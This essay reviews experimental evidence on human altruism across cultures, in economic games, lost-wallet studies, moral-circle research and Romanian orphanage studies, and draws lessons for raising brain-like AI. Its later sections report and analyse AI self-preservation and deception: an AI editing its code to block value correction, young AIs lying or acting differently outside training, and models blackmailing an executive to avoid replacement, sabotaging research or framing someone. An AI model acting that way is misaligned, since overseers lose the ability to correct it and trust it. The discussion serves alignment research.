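Until the late 1990s, nearly everyone who took part in such experiments was a university student, and students behave much alike even in cities as far apart as Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran a standard bargaining game with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, who shared far less than students do. To find out whether the Machiguenga were unusual, a team of field researchers ran the game in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports the results.

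In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. The other can accept or refuse, and if they refuse, neither gets anything. The players don't know who their partner is and play only once. If both cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer, so the first would offer as little as possible. The researchers ran the game with 564 pairs, using sums worth at least a day's wages, and the smallest possible offer was not common in any of the societies they studied.

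| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (offers invented by the researcher) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Shona, Zimbabwe | 44% | 9 of 118 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Students' average offers are usually between 40 and 45 per cent, so these societies fall on both sides of that range. The societies also differed in which offers they refused. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau turned down offers of more than half about as readily as offers of less than half. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less.

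People may make large offers in this game out of kindness or just out of caution. Henrich and colleagues worked out which offer would have earned the most money in each society, given which offers people there refused. In roughly half of the societies where they could do this, the average offer was clearly higher than that. But players didn't know the refusal rates, so someone who feared refusal might have offered just as much out of caution.

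The dictator game removes that motive, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. The team ran it in three societies. On average, the Orma of Kenya gave 31 per cent, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20. Few or no players in these societies gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students.

Two features of a society helped explain the size of its ultimatum offers: how much people traded in markets, and how much their livelihood depended on working with people outside the family. The whale hunters of Lamalera need large crews and made the highest offers. Machiguenga families can support themselves almost alone. Sex, age, schooling and wealth did not consistently predict what an individual would offer. Differences between societies accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance in offers, so most of the variation was among people in the same society.

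In 2010, Henrich's team published a second round of experiments in *Science*, covering 2,148 people in 15 populations. People again made larger offers where they bought more of their food. It is less certain that culture is the cause, because behaviour also varies within a single people. In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) ran a game about contributing to a common fund in 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa. The villages differed about as much as whole societies had in the earlier work. The Hadza data contain a similar hint, with average offers of 40 per cent in a big camp and 27 per cent in small camps.

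These games may also be poor predictors of everyday behaviour. In *Collective action in action*, Gurven and Winking (2008) compared how Tsimane villagers played with how much they shared food and helped others in daily life, and found no relationship. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *On the external validity of social preference games*. So although the games are good evidence that people everywhere will sometimes give up money for a stranger, they are a poor measure of how kind a particular person is.

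### How many people give nothing

The largest summary of dictator games is by Christoph Engel, who in 2011 combined 616 versions of the experiment from more than a hundred papers. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. Those who gave something therefore gave a little over 40 per cent on average.

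Giving nothing does not show that a participant has no concern for others. More than a third of the participants gave nothing, which is many times any reasonable estimate of the rate of psychopathy. A student who keeps the ten dollars may still be devoted to her sister. All she knows about the other player is that they are in the next room and also came to earn money.

Dictators give more when the recipient is less of a stranger. When Charness and Gneezy told dictators the recipient's surname, average giving rose from 18 to 27 per cent. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear a little about them, average giving rose to 52 per cent, and about 40 per cent of dictators gave away more than half. But giving falls by about half when even the experimenter can't tell who gave what.

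Some of the apparent generosity may come from the game's setup, which lets players give money but not take it. In a 2007 test by John List, 71 per cent of players gave something when they could only give or keep. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, only 35 per cent gave anything. Engel found no significant effect of such an option across the studies he combined. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page from a project that tracks replications, Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found that the option had a sizeable and statistically significant effect, but they confirmed his other results.

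So a designer shouldn't read the 64 and 36 per cent as the shares of people who do and don't care about strangers. The same person can fall into either group depending on whether they can see the stranger's face and whether anybody is watching. This dependence on circumstances is more troubling than the 36 per cent for someone hoping to copy human concern into a machine.

### Differences within countries and between them

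Most of the dictators in Engel's summary were students in rich countries. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) instead used representative samples totalling 80,000 people in 76 countries, which hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. They measured altruism by combining the answers to two questions. People said how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a similar amount in local terms, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back.

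Altruism varied substantially between countries, with statistically significant differences in 80 per cent of country pairs. Yet only 12.3 per cent of the variance lay between countries, almost the same share as in the small societies. If the standard deviation of scores worldwide is 1, that of the country averages is √0.123, or about 0.35. The typical gap between two people from the same country is then √(2 × 0.877) ≈ 1.32, and between two people picked from anywhere it is √2 ≈ 1.41, only about 7 per cent wider.

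As in the twin studies, some of the variation among individuals is measurement error, which largely averages out in a country's score. If 40 per cent of the variance in individual scores were noise, countries would account for 0.123 / 0.6, or about 20 per cent, of the real variation. Most of it would still be among people in the same country.

In almost every country, people who scored higher on the social questions were more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help strangers. But Falk and colleagues chose their questions by checking which ones predicted German students' decisions about real money, and some of the questions don't work as well elsewhere. *Using survey questions to measure preferences* (Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel, 2020) repeated the check with poor residents of Nairobi and found that the question about an imaginary donation predicted real giving, but people's ratings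 of their own generosity did not. Countries also rank quite differently on a rival survey that asks how important it is to do something for the good of society, and its correlation with the altruism score across 35 countries was just 0.20.

### Lost wallets

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues observed what people did instead. Their assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries, handed over a wallet they said they had found in the street, asked the person at the counter to take care of it and left. Each of the roughly 17,000 wallets was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of 13 dollars. The researchers then tracked who wrote to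 the owner.

People reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with it. The reporting rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, which surprised the economists asked to predict the result. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing about 94 dollars. The rate there was 46 per cent with no money, 61 per cent with the small sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

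People seem to return wallets partly out of concern for the owner. They returned wallets containing a key, which is valuable only to its owner, more often than wallets with the same money and no key. But the researchers also found that people feel more like thieves when they keep a wallet full of cash. Someone who returns it to avoid that feeling is protecting their self-image and may hardly think about the owner.

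National rates of emailing the owner ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland. Part of this apparent difference in honesty comes from counting only emails. *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 500 wallets left in ten Chinese cities. About as few people emailed the owner as before, but when the researchers checked, more than three-quarters of the wallets were safe and waiting for collection. Many of the people behind the counter had apparently thought the decent thing was to look after the wallet until its owner came back.

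The league tables also disagree with one another. In the global survey, altruism was above the world average in South and East Asia and slightly below it in Western Europe. In the wallet study, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries came out on top and China last. Nobody can sensibly rank whole nations by how much they care when the order depends so much on the question. It is safer to say that in every country some people went to some trouble for a stranger they would never meet, and a great many didn't. (People tend to expect worse. The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 found that lost wallets come back far more often than survey respondents think they will.)

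### Agreement about norms

Cultures differ much less in what they consider good than in how they behave. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages containing such judgements, and all but one were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly from others could earn admiration because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of them. In 2024 Alfano, Cheong and Curry used software to search descriptions of another 196 societies for words connected with the seven behaviours, and again found most of the seven in most societies.

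The agreement is impressive, but it concerns what people praise, which may differ from what they do. A village may condemn theft because theft is a constant problem there, and an anthropologist may then record the condemnation. We also learn little from the descriptions about how a society weighs one norm against another, for example when helping a cousin means cheating a neighbour, and many moral disagreements arise from such conflicts.

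The norms also don't specify who should benefit from them. Helping one's group is considered good everywhere, but the group may be a clan of 80 people. Bravery, another of the seven, often meant bravery in war, and a society could honour all seven behaviours while regularly raiding its neighbours. An AI that had learned these norms perfectly would still need to learn which beings they protect.

People across cultures consistently favour their own group. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), Romano and colleagues had 18,411 people play a game in which each player could pay to benefit a partner. Players cooperated more with partners from their own country than with foreigners, and the size of this preference was similar across the nations studied. Defenders of the brain-like approach are right that concern for others appears everywhere, but a preference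 for one's own group does too.

### Who is inside the moral circle

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare matters to them for its own sake. Byrnes traces its shape to the inborn cues that drew four-year-old Anna's attention to Tom. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch among these cues. Each can trigger the "person here" signal, which learning then extends to people who are absent.

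Family members provide all of these cues thousands of times in a child's first years, so nearly everyone's circle of concern includes them. Bacteria have no face or voice and provide none of the cues, so practically nobody feels for them. For cases in between, such as flies, Byrnes thinks concern depends on the person and the culture. It can also change. A man who has always thought of bees as little machines may begin to worry about them after reading an essay or noticing that his friends have started to worry, and people can also lose such concern.

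These cues are crude. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* compares them to an inborn spider detector that reacts to harmless centipedes and misses a dangerous spider sitting still. The inborn detectors of newly hatched chicks can be similarly crude. Lorenzi and Vallortigara (2021) describe chicks that hatched in darkness and, before they had seen anything else, preferred a stuffed hen to the same hen cut up and scrambled, so they had some inborn idea of what to look for. But they liked a stuffed duck just as much, and even a polecat, which eats chickens. The arrangement of head and neck was enough to attract them. Chicks are also drawn to pictures of human faces.

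If human cues are similarly unselective, young children's moral concern should not separate people from animals very sharply. Wilks and colleagues (2021) found roughly this in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. They asked adults and American children aged five to nine whom they would save from danger. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or pigs. The idea that humans matter far more than animals seems to develop late, and children probably learn it from the people around them. If so, a designer who copied only the inborn cues would not copy that idea.

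The circle of moral concern can also include things that feel nothing. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) gives the examples of teddy bears and LaMDA, the Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, tried to help. Byrnes has also speculated that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, which would explain why people there fed and dressed statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, where people draw the line between a person and a statue depends partly on their culture.

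### How the same drive can miss a person

Dehumanisation is the failure to see other people as fully human. In Byrnes's account it doesn't require any fault in a person's drives. Adding the "person here" signal to the earlier formula for compassion gives

reward = person signal × stakes × friendliness × apparent pleasure,

where the person signal is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Anything that sets one of these to the wrong value can make sympathy miss its target. An onlooker may simply not be thinking about the victim. He may notice the victim but take in only a deformity, or see something like a machine, so that the person signal stays off. Both of these make the reward zero. If the victim seems unimportant, the stakes are low and the sympathy is faint. If the victim seems to be an enemy, sympathy turns to spite. Finally, a slave owner may persuade himself that his slaves are happy,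 in which case his sympathy works properly on false information.

These failures are often convenient, because an onlooker can relieve his discomfort by helping, but looking away is usually easier. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes treats this as the normal result of sympathy, and is more puzzled that people ever do pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they want others to admire their compassion, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that love and the wish for company keep them close. One experiment fits the idea that people adjust their perceptions to suit themselves. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people who expected to eat meat in a few minutes attributed less of a mind to the animal than people who expected to eat fruit.

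Nazi Germany is a thoroughly documented case. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) counted the words for mental states in propaganda about Jews between 1927 and 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propagandists wrote less and less about Jews as people who could feel. Once the mass killing had begun, they wrote more about Jews as people who plan and intend. In Byrnes's terms, the earlier texts would have weakened the person signal. The later ones would have made friendliness more negative, because they gave Jews minds in order to portray them as plotting enemies. Word counts can't show what readers felt, but the killers' conduct suggests that many of them still had sympathy to suppress. Shooting families at close range distressed the SS men who did it, which is partly why the SS began to use gas vans in 1941. Their commanders responded to the distress by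 finding a method that kept the victims out of sight, not by sparing them.

Psychologists disagree about how much dehumanisation contributes to violence, because many killers humiliate their victims first, which makes little sense unless the killers see them as human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) offer a partial answer in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. In their experiments, describing people as less than human made participants more willing to harm them for gain, but not as deserved punishment. This fits the formula quite well, because dehumanising victims removes the sympathy that would stop someone from hurting them for money, but doesn't help a person who wants revenge on someone who can suffer.

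### Why the choice of target matters more for an AI

Caring at least a little about some other people is about as close to universal as anything in human psychology. How strong that concern is and whom it covers are much less settled. In a powerful AI, weak concern and narrow concern would not be equally dangerous.

Imagine an AI that cares fully about 1,000 insiders, perhaps its developers, and gives everyone else a weight of w. It is considering a plan that would benefit each insider by b and cost each of eight billion outsiders c. If it adds everything up, it will go ahead when

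1,000 × b > 8,000,000,000 × w × c.

With w at 0.01, a hundredth of the concern it has for insiders, the AI would reject the plan unless each insider gained 80,000 times what each outsider lost. Even weak concern would protect outsiders fairly well. With w at zero, the AI would go ahead however much the plan harmed outsiders, and with w below zero, it would count their losses as a benefit. Both of these AIs would be devoted to their insiders, so tests that involved only insiders would show nothing wrong.

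Human sympathy doesn't add up across people like this, so even the protection that weak concern offers may not carry over to a brain-like AI. Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to medical treatment for sick children. People gave more when they saw one child's name and picture than when they saw those of eight children. An AI with the same kind of sympathy might do a lot for one person it can see and very little for a billion people it knows only as a number.

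Moral concern that extends too widely could also become dangerous. Byrnes worries that an AI might waste resources on teddy bears, but their number is at least limited. Software can produce billions of talking characters with faces, and an AI that felt as much concern for each of them as for a person could conclude that humans were a small minority whose interests should give way. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AI's cues to people only, and to let animals benefit indirectly, since most people want them treated well. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech, but animated characters have both, so the detector would also have to learn to tell people from good imitations.

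People differ in whom they include in their moral circles, and this gives outsiders some protection. When one person despises certain people, others usually know them as family, customers or fellow believers and will often stand up for them. Copies of a single AI would not provide this protection, because they would all exclude the same people.

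## Choosing an AI's upbringing

An AI's designer can control far more of its environment than parents can of a child's. That control answers the objection from human diversity only if the environment can change how much a learner cares about others. Twin studies found that the home makes little difference, but nearly all the homes in those studies provided food, conversation and somebody who came when the child cried. Many children in Romanian state institutions had almost no conversation and nobody who reliably came when they cried.

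### Children from Romanian institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. It began in April 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 6 to 31 months (22 on average). According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers left out children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormal head size. They then drew names from a hat to assign half of the children to foster families that the team had found and trained, while the other half stayed where they were. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

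The review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that the institutions had 12 children for each caregiver. The trial probably understates what a family can do, because the researchers did nothing to keep the other half of the children in the institutions, and many of them later moved to some kind of family. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children in the trial had spent from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in an institution.

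Foster care improved the children's relationships. Smyke and her colleagues found that at 42 months old, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with under a fifth of those assigned to stay in institutions and about two-thirds of those raised at home. Some neglected children are withdrawn and seek comfort from nobody, while others are overfriendly, approach any adult and may walk off with a stranger. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that withdrawn behaviour decreased in Bucharest once children had families, but overfriendliness decreased more slowly. In Byrnes's terms, an overfriendly child may have a working drive for company that never attached to particular people.

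*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* summarises the result most relevant to alignment, which concerns callousness at age 12. Children assigned to stay in institutions and those placed in foster care did not differ significantly in their average scores, but the institutional group was 7.2 times more likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. That ratio probably depends on a small number of children, so its exact size means little. Foster care had a stronger effect on boys than on girls. Among boys, the caregiver's responsiveness to distress at 42 months helped explain the benefit, but warmth did not. The same review describes a much later and briefer intervention, in which teenagers in foster care who took six weeks of compassion training ended up no less callous than those on a waiting list.

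The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children who left institutions for good. It included 165 children whom families in England adopted from Romania between February 1990 and September 1992, at ages up to 43 months, and 52 British adoptees who had not suffered deprivation. Nobody assigned the Romanian children to institutions at random. But most had entered one within weeks of birth, so obvious disabilities are unlikely to be the reason they were placed there, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*. How long they stayed depended largely on how old they were when the Romanian regime fell in December 1989.

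Almost all the extra risk was among children who had spent more than six months in an institution. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that those who left earlier did about as well as the British adoptees. Twenty-six of the 165 Romanian children showed quasi-autism, a pattern of behaviour that resembles autism. Some problems lasted into adulthood. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* lists adult autism and overfriendliness with strangers as specific effects of early deprivation. *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* adds attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, based on a follow-up at ages 22 to 25.

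Intelligence largely recovered. In 2017 the team reported in *The Lancet* that children with long deprivation had often scored very low at ages 6 and 11 but were in the normal range as young adults. Their emotional problems, however, hardly differed from those of the other children at 11 and 15, then got much worse by their early twenties.

These studies show that an upbringing can do lasting social damage, but it took conditions far worse than ordinary bad parenting. Even then, the children assigned to stay in institutions were on average no more callous than the foster children. This is mildly encouraging for an AI designer because it suggests that human concern for others can usually survive a very poor environment.

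Some of the harm from neglect may also have no counterpart in software. At about age 12, deprived children in Bucharest were worse at learning which cues lead to rewards, and this partly accounted for their social problems. So neglect may have impaired their ability to learn, as well as depriving them of good experiences to learn from. An AI's learning algorithm doesn't need touch or conversation to grow, but nobody knows which experiences an AI's drives would need instead.

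### Why loving care would not be enough

People new to alignment often suggest bringing up an AI in a loving family. Yudkowsky criticised this idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), which takes its name from the plot of an old science fiction show. A captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship fly through asteroids and brings it to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky argues that parental love is also a lever, which depends on machinery in the child, and that people forget about this machinery because every child has it, whereas parenting varies.

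He adds that a conditional response needs more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required to grow the fur, plus a way to sense the cold and trigger the growth. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up among adults speaking a mixture of broken languages develop a creole, a full language with grammatical rules that the adults' speech lacked.

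Experiments with other species support the general point. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. In nine months she learned to use a spoon and obey simple commands but never spoke, while the boy started imitating her food barks. Gua had a primate's social drives, whereas Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

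Yudkowsky concludes that programming an AI to be nice unconditionally would be easier than programming it to become nice if its parents treat it well. This is less convincing for a brain-like AI. Genes can specify fur, but kindness has to be directed at people, and Turner's argument about learned concepts applies to programmers as well as to genes, so there may be no way to program in unconditional kindness. Yudkowsky accepts that some information must come from the environment, and says the hard part is designing how the AI responds to it.

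In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that training matters more than design once an AI is capable enough. He thinks that only a narrow range of minds works well, and that the need to cooperate on a large scale pushes such minds towards something like human values. Byrnes replied with the example of a chess program that wanders around a family home until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years. It would live in the same house as a child but have nothing like a childhood. Children usually play with one another because their brains make them want to.

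Viteri agreed that a programmer has to put something in, but thought it could be quite minimal. Even he expects AI to become smart before it becomes wise, and imagines it later regretting that it killed people as a teenager. Byrnes has the stronger argument for brain-like AI, because what a system learns from a family depends on what it notices and finds rewarding.

David Jilk, Seth Herd and two colleagues made a more careful proposal in 2017. They would first give an AI human-like drives that promote social interaction, and then raise it among people. They suggested that such drives might be essential for developing its intelligence as well as for making it friendly. Byrnes agrees that the drives have to come first. He guesses that raising the AI in a loving human family would probably then work, though he doubts it is necessary or practical.

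Herd has since become more pessimistic. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he stands by much of the earlier paper's logic but rejects its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he says he only half endorsed at the time. He now thinks AI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He also says that humans behave well only within a particular social setting, which an AI would not share even if it had those instincts. The Romanian studies can't settle this second doubt, because all the children they followed went on to live among other humans of roughly equal power.

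The idea of parenting an AI still has supporters. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends a style that supports the AI's autonomy without letting it do whatever it likes. For example, developers would discuss updates with the AI and would not announce plans to shut it down. A human teenager might well respond with trust, but an AI would do so only if its design made it value respect. The proposal therefore depends on the same missing machinery.

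### After the AI leaves home

Byrnes's basic formula is that suitable innate social drives plus suitable life experience produce an AI with prosocial values. In January 2026 he warned that engineers would not fully control that experience. Those who use reinforcement learning are accustomed to choosing everything a system encounters in training, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning after release, so its training environment would come to include the real world, which nobody controls. He compares this to parents who successfully shape a child's behaviour for years, until the child moves to a distant city and finds that other habits and beliefs suit them better.

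The learning rule from the example of Anna and Tom shows how an early lesson could fade. Let v be the value that an AI places on honesty at the end of its childhood, and w the value that its rewards in the real world would eventually teach it. If each relevant experience closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, then after n experiences

value = w + (v − w)(1 − η)ⁿ.

With η at 0.001, 90 per cent of the childhood's influence remains after 100 experiences, half after about 700 and 1 per cent after about 4,600. In the long run, the AI's honesty depends on w, which comes from its drives and the world it lives in. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a starting point, that designers who want an AI to stay aligned for years should mostly ignore its childhood.

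He acknowledges, however, that people from very different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, and that the Romanian institutions left lasting effects. People might eventually settle into whichever culture suits them best if they had unlimited time, but they don't, and an AI may have even less time before its decisions become permanent. In the example above, an AI that takes an irreversible action after 100 experiences will act on values that still come mostly from its childhood.

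An AI might also stop its values from changing. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of avoiding cigarettes to prevent addiction. An AI could similarly avoid experiences that would change what it wants. It could also edit its own code to set the learning rate to zero, which is far easier than brain surgery. This could protect good values from corruption, but it could also let an AI with bad values prevent its programmers from correcting them.

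Byrnes thinks an AI would usually want to preserve its values, for the same reason that an AI trying to cure cancer would resist a change of goal. But he doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires and say they have grown wiser.

If this argument is right, childhood matters more for a powerful AI than his starting point suggests. An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to protect its values and an easy way to do it. Its upbringing would then have the most influence before it could lock those values in. Designers would need the values to be good by then, and they might not know when the AI had reached that point.

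Locking in values doesn't guarantee stable behaviour either. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish a change in what an agent wants from a change in how it understands the world. Someone who learns to like mushrooms has changed what they want, whereas someone who decides that cows count as pets may treat cows differently because they already wanted to protect pets. Fixing an AI's goals prevents the first kind of change but makes the second more dangerous, because the AI can't form new attachments that might compensate. Humans can form such attachments, so a Christian who loses their faith often goes on helping the poor because helping has become rewarding in itself.

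Byrnes thinks the human brain partly solves the problem by limiting when it learns certain things. In his account, the circuit that recognises people in our thoughts learns only when a person is actually present. At other times it stays active but doesn't update, so people don't unlearn compassion by thinking about strangers they will never meet. A designer might copy this arrangement, which would protect an AI's concern for absent people while letting it learn about everything else.

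### Twenty years in a week

Raising an AI in a family would also be slow. Byrnes estimates that silicon chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running many calculations in parallel, they could simulate a brain at 1,000 times human speed. Twenty years of experience would then take

20 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 7.3 days.

The real figure could be much lower or higher. But at this speed, if a parent took five seconds to answer a question, the AI would wait the equivalent of 83 minutes. If its upbringing included 5,000 hours of live conversation, one person talking around the clock would need about 208 days. A developer would probably have to repeat the process many times to get it right, while competitors who skipped the conversations could finish each attempt in a week.

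Developers could save time by having many copies of the AI talk to different people, then merging what the copies learned. With 100 copies, the 5,000 hours would take about two days. Byrnes thinks these parallel conversations might teach the AI nearly as much as consecutive ones would, especially if the parallel conversations covered different topics. However, each meeting between friends depends on the ones before, so a hundred first conversations are not much like a friendship.

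Byrnes also suggests that the AI could learn mostly by watching videos, which a developer can speed up. He believes that people in Western countries overestimate how much children need explicit teaching, and he cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that direct instruction is rare in most cultures. Children can still take an active part by choosing what to watch, predicting what will happen and later practising what they saw.

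Some evidence counts against relying on video. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin. Babies who heard it from a person in the room learned to distinguish its sounds, but babies who saw and heard the same material on a screen did not. An AI could be designed to pay more attention to screens than babies do. The Bucharest result on callousness is a more serious worry, because it suggests that caregivers' responses to an upset child matter, and a recorded caregiver can't respond. Byrnes doesn't expect to eliminate live contact, but thinks it could be a small part of the AI's upbringing.

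A designer might also choose whom the AI admires. People tend to imitate those they like and adopt their values, and to reject the habits of people they find annoying. Parents hope a teenager will admire them rather than a classmate who is failing school and committing violent crimes, but they have little control over this. Byrnes suggests that developers could label the people in videos as admirable or not, or directly adjust how much the AI likes its concept of each person.

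Direct adjustment would require finding the relevant concept inside the AI. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, since the developer would look for the concept after the AI had learned it, whereas genes have to work beforehand. A harder problem is that admirable people have faults, which the AI might copy along with their virtues. The AI could also stop admiring someone after learning more about them. And whoever chose the list would greatly influence the AI's values, including its view of who deserves concern.

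### What designers can do that parents cannot

Developers can also experiment with an AI's upbringing in ways that would be impossible or monstrous with children. Each of these powers is useful only if developers can recognise when an upbringing has failed.

| Power | What it could achieve | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an upbringing | Show how often the same design goes wrong | Developers can tell good results from bad ones |
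| Vary one factor | Show which experiences matter | The test can detect rare failures as well as changes in the average |
| Inspect the AI's internal workings | Reveal bad values before the AI acts on them | Researchers know what concern for people looks like inside a learned system |
| Discard failures | Keep them out of the world | Failures become visible while the AI is still weak enough to stop |

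Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue in *Safe Baby AGI* that any AGI will start out as ignorant as a baby, so developers can give it whatever education they want and intervene long before it is dangerous. They say it should not be hard to notice a young AI acquiring resources, learning harmful skills or radically improving itself. But these are all behaviors, and bad motives would be harder to notice in an AI that was too weak or too cautious to act on them.

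Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, pointed out that a well-behaved young AI is not necessarily friendly. It may have learned to lie, or it may behave differently once it leaves the training environment. It may also misunderstand what counts as a human or as suffering, because nobody thought to teach it something that seemed obvious. Ben Goertzel, who led a project to build an AGI called OpenCog, replied that his system stored its goals explicitly, so researchers could check them while it was young and watch for bad trends as it grew. Those checks would help to detect lying, but another commenter observed that researchers can learn little from a system's current behaviour about what it will do in very different circumstances. A brain-like AI would also be harder to check because it would learn most of its values, and those values would not be labelled.

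The choice of test matters even when nobody is hiding anything, because comparing averages can miss the rare extreme cases, which matter most for a powerful AI. If the Bucharest team had compared only average callousness scores, they would have found no significant effect of foster care and missed the difference among the most callous children.

Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. Suppose one upbringing produces an AI without concern for people 5 per cent of the time and another does so 1 per cent of the time. A developer would need about 280 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The developer would need about 6,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a single upbringing fails less than once in 2,000 attempts. At a week per run, 1,000 machines could do this in six weeks,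 which is expensive but not absurd. However, if some failures can pass the test, the developer would learn nothing from 6,000 clean results about how common those failures are.

Problems can also appear after testing has finished. Researchers had followed the Romanian adoptees closely since early childhood, but the adoptees' emotional difficulties were hardly visible at 15 and obvious in their twenties. Developers could also simulate an AI's adult life, but the simulation would have to convincingly include the powers and opportunities the AI would later have.

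The experiments might harm the AI too. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious. If he is right, testing the effects of neglect would mean neglecting something that can suffer, and discarding thousands of failed AIs would be hard to justify.

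## What controlled training has achieved in language models

Developers of language models already have most of the control over upbringing that the designer of a brain-like AI would want. They choose every document used in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. They also choose the examples and rewards for post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant. Some also publish a description of the character they are aiming for. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values it wants its model Claude to have and admits that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect them.

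### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in invented dilemmas. In one, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that it is about to be replaced by a new system and that the man in charge of the change is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude not to behave this way. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

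The team first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then had the model answer under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted the instructions before training on the answers. The model did the right thing in both sets of examples, but was more likely to explain why in the new set. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

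In the most efficient training data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user had a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gave them thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens in which the AI faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

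Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broad automated audit that covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not, scored about the same on the blackmail test. But Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

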